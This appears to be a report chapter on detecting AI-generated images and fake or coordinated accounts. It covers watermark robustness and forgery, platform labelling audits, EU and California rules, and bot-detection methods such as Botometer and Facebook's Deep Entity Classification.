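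A detector's false alarm rate can depend more on its rule for accepting a message than on its neural network. The detector for TrustMark, an open watermark from Adobe, accepts any message that its error correction can repair into a valid one. In the same test, the detectors for TrustMark's four variants reported a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of the unmarked images. An image counted if any of four versions of that image triggered the detector.

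### What ordinary edits do to a watermark

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of edit. They set each detector's threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.1%. The table gives the share of marked pictures that each detector found. Where the paper reports a range, the table uses the midpoint.

| Watermark | Edits of random strength | Strongest edits | Strongest combined edits |
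|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 99.98% | 99.72% | 98.1% |
| WAM | 90.6% | 83.4% | 56.0% |
| Video Seal 1.0 | 88.8% | 76.8% | 31.2% |
| TrustMark-Q | 78.8% | 68.8% | 21.5% |

SynthID-O also did best when people looked for visible flaws in marked and unmarked pictures. However, Google chose the edits and tested its own product. A false positive rate of 0.1% is also too high for a large platform. If 1% of a billion daily uploads had the mark, the detector would find nearly all 10 million of them and wrongly flag about 990,000 others. The published figures don't show what share of marked pictures the detector would still find at a stricter threshold.

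Kazempourradi and colleagues tested only openly available watermarks, so their results don't cover SynthID. The better ones survived compression, resizing, blur and brightness changes, but cropping was much harder to survive. When a crop kept 70% of each side, TrustMark's decoder read only about 60% of the bits correctly, and guessing would give 50%. WAM, which checks each part of the picture separately for the mark, read 96% of the bits correctly after a crop that kept half of each side.

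OpenAI says that watermarks can survive screenshots better than signed records, but the TrustMark watermark failed when researchers placed the picture inside a screenshot template. Both may be true, because a screenshot of the picture alone does little more than resize it, while one that includes an app's menus and buttons also shrinks the picture and moves it within the frame.

### SynthID for sound, and who can read the marks

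For sound, SynthID turns the recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is over time. It adds the mark to the chart and converts the result back into sound. Google DeepMind (2023) designed the mark to survive added noise, MP3 compression and changes of speed. The last of these is ambitious. In the 2026 benchmark, the full 16-bit message of AudioSeal, an open audio watermark, could be recovered from only 24% of edited clips, and from none after a change of pitch, tempo or speed.

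By 19 May 2026 Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio, according to PPC Land. On the same day OpenAI began adding SynthID to images made with ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and its developer interface. It extended this to supported audio on 31 July, and in October expanded its provenance work to text in the EU to comply with the AI Act.

OpenAI has a public web tool that checks files for signed records and SynthID watermarks. Developers can run the same checks automatically on files of up to 50 MiB and audio of up to 60 seconds. OpenAI warns that edits can weaken a watermark until the tool no longer finds it. The tool can't check video, according to EBU Spotlight. Google's detector reads watermarks from several companies, including Google, OpenAI and NVIDIA, and Google is opening it to everyone, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*.

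TikTok announced an invisible watermark "that only we can read" in *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025). It planned to add the mark to videos made with its own AI tools and to uploads that arrive with Content Credentials. If someone downloads such a video, removes the Content Credentials and uploads it to TikTok again, TikTok can still recognise it. Instagram and YouTube can't read the mark if the person posts the video there instead.

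### Restoring a lost record

A watermark can hold only a little information, but it can include an identifier that links to a full signed record stored online. A fingerprint can link to the same record without changing the picture.

Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, worked out what a checker could conclude from signed records, watermarks and fingerprints together. They listed 60 possible combinations of results and found that 20 justify high confidence. All 20 depend on one of two routes:

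- The file still has its signed record, the signature is valid, and the cryptographic hash in the record matches the file.
- The watermark leads to a stored record, and the hash in that record matches the file.

The second route restores full confidence only if the picture data are unchanged, for example when a website has removed only the record. Once a platform has compressed the picture, the hash can't match. Young and colleagues then class the result as low confidence, since someone may have edited the content, and advise against presenting it to the public as certain. They would still give such results to investigators, which seems right, because a fact-checker who traces a cropped picture of the dam to an OpenAI record can compare the crop with the original.

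The ratio of 20 to 60 counts types of result, not files, so it doesn't measure how often the checks succeed, although The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* calls it sobering. Young and colleagues expect most files to produce no result until more tools sign their output.

Fingerprints never justify high confidence in this scheme, because two different pictures can have similar ones, but they do recover some records that watermarks lose. Kazempourradi and colleagues repeated their test of 35 edits on photos marked with TrustMark. The watermark gave the exact identifier for 62% of the copies, the DINOv2-S fingerprint identified 61%, and at least one worked for 69%. If they had failed independently, the combined figure would have been about 85%, but both failed on large crops, strong rotations and screenshot templates.

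Reading an identifier from a watermark is harder than confirming an expected message. At a strength of 0.15, PixelSeal's decoder read 98.8% of the bits correctly after JPEG compression, and every picture passed the test against its known message. But all 256 bits were correct in only 31.8% of the pictures, and a single wrong bit can make a look-up fail. Error correction solves much of this problem but shortens the message the watermark can carry.

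### Deliberate removal and forged marks

Ordinary edits damage a mark by accident, but the watermark removal challenge at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, tested deliberate removal. Young and colleagues report that the winning entry removed marks almost perfectly with minimal loss of image quality, and that another study found much the same for speech. They conclude that skilled attackers can remove even the best invisible marks. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite an attack by Jiang and colleagues that evaded detection with less visible change than compression or blurring causes, so the damage to the picture would do little to deter attackers.

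None of these results gives a removal rate for SynthID. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible, and aim to make attacks too resource-intensive to carry out at scale for people who don't have the model.

A forged mark can make genuine content look fake. If someone put an AI mark on a real photograph of a burst dam, officials could dismiss it. Young and colleagues consider copying a mark from one file to another difficult but possible, and they give no success rate. Better figures exist for forged fingerprint matches, which could attach one picture's signed record to another. Kazempourradi and colleagues gave an attacker full knowledge of each fingerprinting method and limited how much any pixel could change.

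| Fingerprint | Largest change per pixel, in brightness levels | Forged matches |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of the 2021 descriptor contest | 4 | 87% |
| SSCD | 4 | 60% |
| SSCD | 8 | 97% |
| DINOv2-S | 8 | 36% |
| PDQ | 16 | 6% |

The methods that found the most copies in ordinary use were also the easiest to fool. PDQ was much harder to fool, and the few forgeries that succeeded needed changes large enough to visibly damage the picture.

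Several defences make forgery harder. Google trains SynthID to tie each mark to the content of its picture, so the mark is less likely to work on another picture. A service can also require both the right message and a matching fingerprint, as Gowal and colleagues suggest. *Interoperable Provenance Authentication of Broadcast Media* (2024) treats a watermark's contents as untrusted until a cryptographic check confirms them.

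But an attacker can discredit a genuine photograph without forging a watermark. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who makes a trivial edit to a genuine picture with an AI tool, which correctly adds its watermark. A checker that reports only "AI watermark found" would mislead people. Google's *SynthID Detector* reduces this risk by showing which areas of an image are likely to contain the mark.

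### Are removable marks still worth having?

Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said in an interview quoted by The Decoder that skilled people and governments could get around the tools Microsoft describes, but that wide adoption would make deceiving the public "significantly harder". Most people who re-share a picture of the dam aren't trying to hide where it came from, and they have no reason to remove a mark they can't see. For most copies, it therefore matters more that the mark survives ordinary edits than that it resists attack.

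This argument does not hold if the person who starts the rumour removes the mark before the first upload, because all later copies will then lack it, even those shared innocently. Like signed records, watermarks are therefore most useful against pictures that someone made openly, perhaps as a joke, and that others later passed off as real.

A watermark is harder to remove when the detector is secret, because an attacker can't test whether an attempt has worked. Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before a company opens its detector to the public. OpenAI limits how many checks an organisation can make and forbids repeated queries aimed at evading the watermark.

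Secrecy also prevents outside checks. *Interoperable Provenance Authentication of Broadcast Media* argues that a secret watermark offers only weak assurance, since outsiders can't fully assess its security. TikTok's mark is an extreme case, because nobody outside the company can measure how many unmarked videos its detector wrongly flags. A company could give vetted researchers access to its detector, which would let them measure error rates without giving every attacker a testing tool. Google did something similar when it let journalists and media professionals test its SynthID portal before opening it more widely.

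### Pictures that never get a mark

As with signing, anyone who runs a downloaded image model can skip the step that adds a watermark. Google and OpenAI can enforce that step because they run their models on their own computers. Some methods build the mark into the generator instead. Stable Signature, for example, retrains the part of the model that produces the final pixels, so every picture comes out marked. This keeps users from leaving out the mark by accident, but someone who controls the model can retrain or replace that part.

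Gowal and colleagues say that a watermark becomes particularly easy to remove if its decoder network is public, and that false positives then become the greater concern.

Other developers could mark their output but choose not to. Many makers of AI image tools have little incentive to adopt provenance standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*. If half of the AI-made pictures on a platform come from tools that add no mark, even a perfect watermark detector would find at most half of them.

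Laws are beginning to give companies more reason to mark AI output. The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-detectable form, as far as technically feasible. Providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. From January 2027, according to Young and colleagues, California's AI Transparency Act bars platforms that host generative AI systems from knowingly offering any that add no lasting mark. The rule could affect open models through the sites that distribute them, but not copies people have already downloaded.

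## Do platforms read and show the marks?

A signed record or watermark informs viewers only if the platform checks for it and displays a label. Platforms rarely publish how often this works, so outsiders have tested it by making AI pictures and videos, posting them and counting how many were labeled.

### What the audits found

In October 2025, for *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters made one video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirmed that the file had Content Credentials and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. No platform kept the credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube indicated that the video wasn't real, in a notice that viewers had to open the description to see. The notice read "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI.

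The test used only one video, so it can't give a success rate. It is good evidence that platforms were dropping the records, but weaker evidence that they broke promises, because some had never promised to label AI-made video. TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use Content Credentials to do this, but Meta and Pinterest had promised it only for images, and Snapchat appeared to have no connection with the standard.

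Indicator ran a larger audit in the same month. Over three weeks, its staff published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own in-app tool. Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own generators, which poor coordination with other companies hardly explains. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and said that labelling would improve.

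In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The table combines Indicator's results with details of the audit from IPTC.

| Platform | Share labelled | Files it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All from OpenAI and Google, none from Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's, but not Google's |
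| YouTube | About 50% | All from OpenAI, none from Meta |
| TikTok | About a third | None from Meta |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Some from Meta |

### Why the same file gets a label in one place only

LinkedIn reads the signed C2PA records that OpenAI and Google write but not the plain IPTC tag that Meta's generator writes, and Instagram seems to do the opposite. Pinterest reads the IPTC tag and OpenAI's C2PA records, but not Google's more complex records, which use a different version of the C2PA specification. A picture of the burst dam would therefore get a label on both LinkedIn and Pinterest if it was made with ChatGPT, on LinkedIn but not Pinterest if it was made with Google's Gemini, and on Pinterest but not LinkedIn if it was made with Meta's generator.

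This probably explains why LinkedIn and Pinterest both scored 67%. If the test files came in equal numbers from the three companies, a platform that recognised two companies' files and missed the third's would score exactly two thirds. The score therefore depends on the mix that the testers chose. If $w_g$ is the share of a platform's AI content that comes from generator $g$, and $r_g$ is the share of that generator's files that the platform labels, then overall recall is

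$$R = \sum_g w_g\, r_g$$

If 30% of the AI content on a platform came from OpenAI's tools, 20% from Google's, 10% from Meta's and 40% from tools that leave no mark, LinkedIn's reader would catch 50% of it and Pinterest's 40%. These shares are invented, but real recall is probably lower than the two audits suggest, because both relied mainly on tools whose makers had promised to mark their output.

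Instagram's reading of the plain tag alone can't explain its score. If the images were split evenly, 35 of the 105 would have come from Meta's generator, so Instagram would have missed more than half of its parent company's images. By the same reasoning, YouTube would have missed about half of the files from its owner, Google, although the mix of files posted there may have been different.

The device used for the upload also made a difference, probably because saving an AI video to a laptop before posting it on another platform removed the metadata (Mantzarlis, 2025, *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*). Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. A missing label could therefore mean that the platform never received the mark, or that it read the mark and didn't show it.

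### Checking a file yourself

Someone who suspects that an unlabelled picture came from a particular company's AI generator can upload it to that company's detector, if it has one. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for such detectors at 13 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney and TikTok. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven of the 13 appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of the other six companies, only one had a detector that recognised every image made with its own generator. This is a strict test, since a detector failed if it missed even one image.

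Reuters found in July 2026 that Meta's new public detector missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped, according to EBU Spotlight. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. Google's detector also failed on a photograph of a screen showing a Google-made picture.

Most of these tools look only for marks from one company or a few partners. TikTok's detector, for example, covers AI tools from its parent company, ByteDance, such as the video editor CapCut. A fact-checker with a picture of unknown origin therefore has to try several detectors.

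### Billions of labels without a denominator

Platforms' own figures are much more favourable. The largest is TikTok's 3 billion AI labels, which C2PA (2026) announced in July. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that between 1 and 29 October 2024 people saw "AI info" labels on over 360 million items on Facebook and over 330 million on Instagram.

These counts aren't enough to calculate recall, because nobody has published the total number of AI-made items posted on either company's platforms. If Instagram had 400 million AI-made items that month, 330 million correct labels would mean a recall of 83%. If it had 2.4 billion, recall would be 14%, the rate Indicator measured in 2026.

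The numerator is uncertain too. Meta had labelled real photographs with minor AI edits, so some of the 330 million may not have been AI-made in any sense that matters to viewers. Meta, like TikTok, also counts labels that uploaders added themselves, which don't show how well its software reads marks.

Meta's report also shows that people rarely interact with the label. Instagram displayed it over a trillion times in those 29 days, and people tapped it or took some other action about 60 million times. That is roughly once per 17,000 displays, compared with about once per 15,000 on Facebook. Almost all of the label's effect must therefore come from the words "AI info", which don't tell people whether AI made the whole picture or removed a speck of dust.

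### New rules at YouTube, X and Instagram

YouTube has since fixed the problem of the hidden notice, announcing in *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026) that labels on realistic AI content would appear below long videos and on top of short ones. In May 2026, it also began adding labels automatically when its systems detected significant realistic AI use that the uploader hadn't declared. Uploaders can remove a label they think is wrong, unless they made the video with YouTube's own AI tools or the file has a C2PA record showing that it is entirely AI-made. YouTube says that a label alone does not change how it recommends a video.

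X showed examples of new AI labels at an industry event in November 2026. Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, reports that the labels would explain how someone used AI in a post and why X's software flagged it. This would address the main weakness of Meta's label. People could also dispute a specific explanation, and X hopes to use their corrections to improve the software.

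Instagram has gone further by adding a penalty. On 2 December 2026 it announced that it would stop recommending accounts that fail to label realistic AI images and videos (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). It had already made a similar rule for profiles built around an AI-generated person. When Instagram introduced a label for these profiles in May, it said the label would not affect their reach, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*.

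Hutchinson writes that Instagram already required people to label AI content, but according to a Meta help page, realistic video and sound need a label and images are exempt. The December rule may therefore add a labeling requirement for images as well as a penalty.

The penalty makes false positives more harmful, because wrongly flagged users lose reach instead of just getting an unwanted label. If 5% of posts were undeclared AI content, and Instagram's software caught half of them and wrongly flagged 1% of all other posts, about 28% of the flagged posts would be false positives. Instagram admits that its systems "may not always get this right" and lets people ask for a review. It has not published an error rate.

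### What the law requires

Until 2026 most of this was voluntary. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law, told Indicator that its March audit confirmed voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". The table lists the main duties in the EU and California.

| Who must act | What they must do | From |
|---|---|---|
| EU: providers of AI generators first sold from 2 August 2026 | Mark output in a machine-readable form | 2 August 2026 |
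| EU: providers of older generators | The same | 2 December 2026 |
| EU: those who use AI to publish deepfakes and some kinds of text | Label them visibly | 2 August 2026 |
| California: makers of AI generators | Add hidden marks and offer a free checking tool | 2 August 2026, extended on 30 September |
| California: large online platforms | Detect origin data and show it to users | 1 January 2027 |

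The EU's later deadline comes from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July. That deadline has passed, so the marking duty now covers both old and new generators, including those that produce text. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, companies that break the transparency rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and nobody has to label content published before the rules began. A voluntary code gives more detail on how to comply. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version on 10 June, and by August the section that commits companies to building a detector had 82 signatories.

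These rules would not have changed much in Indicator's audits. The AI Act requires companies that provide generators to mark their output, but it does not require platforms to read the marks on other companies' files. The amended Act does make the EU's AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems built into the largest platforms, including Instagram's and TikTok's own AI tools. China is stricter with platforms. Since September 2025, it has required them to review and label AI content themselves, as Mantzarlis notes.

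California rewrote its rules for generators soon after they took effect. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the new act, SB 1000, removed the exemption for generators with fewer than a million monthly users. Hidden marks must include the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and a unique identifier. They must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", which is a demanding standard because skilled attackers can strip even the best watermarks. The act covers pictures altered with AI, unless the changes are minor, such as cropping or resizing. Companies may rely on someone else's checking tool, so the seven without a detector in August may find it easier to comply. SB 1000 also dropped the requirement to offer users a visible label.

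California's rules for platforms most directly address the failures found in the audits. From January, large platforms must check the content they distribute for origin data, tell users when the data shows that AI made or substantially altered the content, and let users inspect the data, according to LexBlog. Platforms must not remove the data, as all eight did in The Washington Post's test. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* gives the penalty as $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. CalMatters' *AB 2713* describes a 2026 bill to revise the platforms' duties, so the rules that apply in January may differ from those passed in 2025.

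California's law does not oblige platforms to recognise an AI picture that arrives with no mark.

### How labels and missing labels change what people believe

The Washington Post cites research by Arosha Bandara of the Open University and Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo, who found that labelling content as AI-generated effectively told people it was fake. The effect on unlabelled content is harder to judge. Maurice Jakesch, a computational social scientist at Bauhaus-University Weimar, warned in Indicator's March report that incomplete labelling "may have unexpected consequences on online trust".

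A missing label, like a missing signed record, gives a viewer little information unless the platform labels most AI pictures. Suppose that 20% of the pictures in a feed are AI-made and that no real picture has a label. If the platform labels 67% of the AI pictures, 7.6% of the unlabelled pictures are AI-made. If it labels 14%, about 18% of the unlabelled pictures are AI-made, which is close to the 20% for the whole feed. Viewers don't know what share of AI pictures a platform labels, so someone who learns to trust unlabelled pictures on LinkedIn may also trust them on Instagram, where a missing label gives almost no information.

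In a 2020 article in Management Science, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues described an experiment with 5,271 people. Fact-check warnings on some false headlines modestly reduced belief in those headlines, but made people rate headlines without a warning as more accurate than a comparison group did. The researchers called this second result the "implied truth effect". In another experiment, which asked people which headlines they would share, the effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified. That is an argument for showing camera records as well as AI labels, though a forged camera record would then do more harm.

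A label can also make people doubt something true. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, in a 2024 article in PNAS Nexus, tested headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Calling a headline AI-generated lowered its perceived accuracy and people's willingness to share it, whether or not it was true and whether a person or an AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of calling a headline false. These results suggest that an AI label would reduce the credibility of an honest AI illustration in a dam safety leaflet, or of a real flood photograph with one repaired speck.

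Both experiments used headlines in surveys, and an AI label on a picture may work differently. People may not notice a small label while scrolling, and a striking picture may persuade them even if they do. The implied truth effect is probably weaker where labels are rare, because viewers who seldom see one have little reason to notice when one is missing.

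## Detecting automated and coordinated accounts

Platforms use copy matching and origin marks to check a post, and they also examine the account behind it. Evidence from the account matters most when the post contains little they can check, as with a newly typed rumour that no fact-checker has seen.

### Fake, automated and coordinated accounts

People often use "bot" for any suspicious account, which blurs three properties. A fake account represents nobody real, or misrepresents who runs it. An automated account posts through software at least some of the time. Coordinated accounts act together while posing as independent. Accounts that post about the dam could have any mixture of these.

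| Account | Fake | Automated | Coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A water authority's account on which software posts river levels every hour | No | Yes | No |
| Ten invented residents, all typed by one person | Yes | No | Yes |
| 500 invented residents run by a program | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neighbours who openly agree to share the same warning | No | No | No, though they act together |

A detector for one property can miss accounts that have only the others. A search for automated accounts would miss the ten invented residents and flag the water authority. Yang, Varol and colleagues point out in *Social Bots* (2023) that some bots share disaster information or new research papers, so automation alone is a poor reason to distrust a post.

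### How Botometer scores an account

Yang and colleagues include the makers of Botometer, the best-known bot detector from outside the platforms. Its early versions described each Twitter account with more than 1,000 features, which are numbers drawn from four sources:

- the profile, such as the ratio of accounts followed to followers
- the text, such as how varied the words are
- the timing, such as how regular the gaps between tweets are
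- the network of accounts with which it interacts.

Botometer feeds these features into a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each classify an account using a series of yes/no questions. The trees are trained on accounts that people have labelled, and an account's score is the share of trees that classify it as a bot. In the developers' tests, early versions of Botometer had an AUC of 0.90 to 0.94, meaning that a randomly chosen bot scored higher than a randomly chosen person 90% to 94% of the time.

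The most useful features depend on the kind of bot. In one dataset, adjective use helped identify spam accounts that advertised products, while accounts sold as fake followers stood out because they followed far more accounts than followed them. Version 4 of Botometer therefore has a separate classifier for each kind of bot and another for people.

Many users misread a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance that the account was a bot. Version 3 added a second number that does estimate this probability, assuming that 15% of all accounts are bots. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how close that figure is to the true share.

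### How often Botometer flags people

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, collected Botometer version 3 scores for 4,134 accounts every day for three months in 2019. They chose mostly clear cases. The people included members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and most of the bots were self-declared. Other accounts came from Botometer's own training data. They then weighted the sample so that 15% of the accounts were bots.

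At a threshold of 0.76, which an earlier study of German party followers had used, 41% of the accounts Botometer flagged as bots belonged to people, and it missed about 80% of the bots. It wrongly flagged only about 2.5% of people, but people far outnumber bots, so even that low rate produces many false flags. When German politicians were the only people in the sample, 76% of the flags were wrong.

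The scores also changed over time, so a count of bots could depend on the day it was made. During the three months, 27.2% of the self-declared bots had scores on both sides of the threshold, as did 7.4% of the German politicians and 0.6% of the American ones.

Botometer's makers replied that some of the German politicians might have automated part of their posting. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians whom the tool had wrongly flagged and found only one possible case, an account that copied its owner's Facebook posts to Twitter. Most of the others had hardly tweeted, which probably left the classifier with too little data. Botometer's makers later added the study's accounts to the training data for version 4. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser accept that version 4 performs better but think its training data for languages other than English are still inadequate.

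Yang and colleagues advise against treating every account above a fixed score as a bot, and suggest comparing the full distribution of scores between two groups of accounts instead. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also advise against a fixed cutoff, but they reject comparing distributions too, because samples with the same share of bots had differently shaped distributions.

Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, go much further. They call the whole field "fundamentally flawed" and say they have yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot. Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), two of whom helped make Botometer, object in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* that this conclusion rests on a single detector and a shifting definition of a bot. For example, Gallwitz and Kreil classified automated news-headline accounts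 as human, while many detectors count any partly automated account as a bot. Cresci and colleagues also argue that politicians and other public figures are unrepresentative, since staff often run their accounts. That objection fairly applies to Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's figures for politicians, but it doesn't account for their overall result, because their sample included ordinary accounts from Botometer's training data.

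### Why simple rules look accurate

*Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) measured how well very simple detectors score on public datasets of labelled accounts. The detectors were decision trees that apply at most four yes-or-no tests in a row. On a widely used dataset from 2017, a single test separated bots from people with 98% accuracy. One such test was whether the account had tweeted the word "earthquake". The dataset's human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, so the test picked up how the accounts had been collected. On a 2020 dataset, checking only whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82% accuracy, five percentage points below the best published detector.

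Such rules often do only slightly better than guessing on other datasets. For each of ten datasets, Hays and colleagues trained a random forest on the other nine and tested it on the one left out. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bots and the share of people classified correctly. Guessing gives 50%. The forests scored between 52% and 62% on seven datasets. They scored between 77% and 84% on the other three, but those datasets shared accounts or collection methods with the training data.

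Cresci and colleagues argue that it is unfair to compare a general-purpose detector with a rule fitted to the dataset used for the comparison. They also point out that Hays and colleagues tested only classifiers trained on labelled accounts, not methods that look for groups of accounts. Both objections have some merit. The cross-tests also used only counts of followers, accounts followed, tweets and lists, so a detector with more features might do better on new datasets. But Yang and colleagues found in their own experiment that classifiers often did poorly on datasets they had not been trained on. A near-perfect score on one public dataset is therefore weak evidence that a detector works on a live platform.

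Outside researchers have also had less data since X ended their free access in 2023, which led to many projects being cancelled or suspended. Yang and colleagues were unsure whether the EU's data-access rules would make up for the loss. Most of the evidence on Botometer concerns Twitter before that change.

### Facebook's Deep Entity Classification

A platform can see much more than a public profile, including the devices and internet addresses from which people log in. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook used this information to find abusive accounts, including fake and hijacked accounts and those that send spam or run scams.

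1. When someone uses an account, the system may schedule a check. It checks new accounts more often than long-active ones.
2. It collects facts about whatever is connected to the account, such as friends, groups, devices and addresses, and then about their connections. To limit the work, it samples at most 50 neighbours for each calculation.
3. It summarises these facts in more than 20,000 numbers, such as the average age of the account's friends.
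4. A neural network condenses the 20,000 numbers into 32. Facebook trained it on about 290 million accounts with rough labels, which came from simple rules, user reports and known attacks.
5. A second classifier, trained on 240,000 accounts that human reviewers had labelled, turns the 32 numbers into a score.

The system leaves out the account's own features, such as whether it posts links. Spammers post many links, so an experimental version that included these features flagged almost everyone who posted one. Spammers can also stop posting links once they know the rule, but they can't easily change how old their friends' accounts are or how many friend requests those friends send. An attacker who registers thousands of accounts from one address leaves evidence of the shared address on all of them.

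Xu and colleagues tested the system on accounts that had passed Facebook's earlier checks. At a precision of 95%, it found 50% of the abusive accounts. A version trained only on the rough labels found 22%, and a conventional classifier based on each account's own behaviour never reached 95% precision.

In live use, precision stayed above 97% for a month. Reviewers labelled random samples and estimated that 3.8% of active accounts were abusive. Facebook estimated that the share would have been 5.2% without the system, which means the system caught about 27% of the abusive accounts that all the other defences had missed.

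The live figure is lower than the 50% in the test, probably because Facebook used a stricter threshold. Half of the test accounts were abusive, so a threshold that gave 95% precision in the test would have given far lower precision in live use.

Facebook made these measurements itself and relied on human reviewers to recognise abuse. Abusive accounts that fooled the reviewers would count as innocent in both the 3.8% and the 5.2%. The company also gave no separate figure for accounts that spread falsehoods. It had seen attackers adapt to earlier detectors within hours and reported no such cases after this launch, but the published recall data cover only one month, and attackers have since had five more years to adapt.

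Facebook also developed a system that learns from the order and timing of an account's interactions. *TIES* (2020) reports that fake accounts and hateful posts attract different interactions from normal ones, and that the descriptors the system produces can improve existing classifiers.

### What removal counts measure

Facebook reported taking down 1.3 billion abusive accounts in the last quarter of 2020, according to conference slides by Xu and colleagues. It removed most of them within minutes of registration, before anyone could use them. Deep Entity Classification removed hundreds of millions of accounts in more than two years, so simple checks at registration must account for most of the 1.3 billion.

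The number of fake accounts a platform removes mainly measures how often attackers try to create them. If a program registers 1,000 accounts, loses them within minutes and does the same again, the platform can report 2,000 removals even though nobody saw a post from any of them. A higher count next quarter could mean better detection or more attempts.

The share of remaining accounts that are abusive is more informative than the number removed. Facebook put it at about 5% of monthly users, which would be more than 100 million accounts. Twitter said that bots were less than 5% of the users it could show ads to, a figure Elon Musk disputed while buying the company. A 2017 study cited by Yang and colleagues estimated that 9% to 15% of active Twitter accounts were bots. The two Twitter estimates cover different groups of users, so both could be right.

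### Linking accounts that post together

Someone who controls many accounts can make each one look ordinary, so coordination detectors compare accounts with each other. The usual method has four steps.

1. Choose an action that would be an odd coincidence if many accounts repeated it, such as reposting the same item or using the same wording. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) also uses videos with the same hashtags in exactly the same order, and similar videos that appear a few minutes apart.
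2. Link two accounts whenever both do this within a set time, and count how often it happens.
3. Drop the weak links, which probably arose by chance.
4. Read off the groups of accounts that are still connected.

If $t_{i,p}$ is the time at which account $i$ reposts item $p$, and $W$ is the time window, the strength of the link between accounts $i$ and $j$ is

$$w_{ij} = \sum_{p} \mathbf{1}\left(|t_{i,p} - t_{j,p}| \le W\right)$$

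where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if both accounts reposted $p$ within the window and 0 otherwise. Suppose that five accounts repost some of five posts about the dam. The table shows how long after each post appeared they did so.

| Post | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 s | 12 s | 20 s | 50 s | – |
| 2 | 3 s | 10 s | 15 s | – | 42 min |
| 3 | 8 s | 11 s | 30 s | 18 min | – |
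| 4 | 4 s | 14 s | 22 s | – | 25 min |
| 5 | – | – | – | 5 min | 5 min 40 s |

With a one-minute window, A, B and C have links of strength 4 with each other. D happened to be quick with post 1, so it has a link of strength 1 with each of them. It also has a link of strength 1 with E. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) tested several filtering rules, including one that keeps links at least as strong as the average plus one standard deviation, rounded up. Here that threshold is 2.3 + 1.5 = 3.8, which rounds up to 4. Only the links among A, B and C are that strong, so these three accounts form the cluster.

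The result depends on the length of the time window. If the rule simply required two shared posts, a five-second window would find no cluster, because no pair shared posts that close together more than once. A one-hour window would put all five accounts in one cluster, including D and E, who may be residents catching up on the news. Published methods use very different windows, and one included in *Detecting Coordinated Activities* uses seven days. *Setting the clock* (2026) concludes that researchers should treat the window's length as a key choice, because short windows miss slower coordination. It also found that overlapping successive windows often adds little.

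A filter based on the average will nearly always keep some links, even in a dataset where nobody is coordinating. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) more broadly criticizes windows and thresholds for reducing a complex phenomenon to a choice between "coordinated" and "not coordinated".

### Half a million duplicate tweets in India

The Indian study of accounts that had copied debunked falsehoods found that fewer than 1% looked like bots. It also examined what else those accounts posted. In February 2023 Shafin and Carbunar collected up to 3,200 recent tweets from each of the 5,493 accounts. After they removed retweets, very short tweets and tweets in languages other than Hindi and English, about 5.1 million remained.

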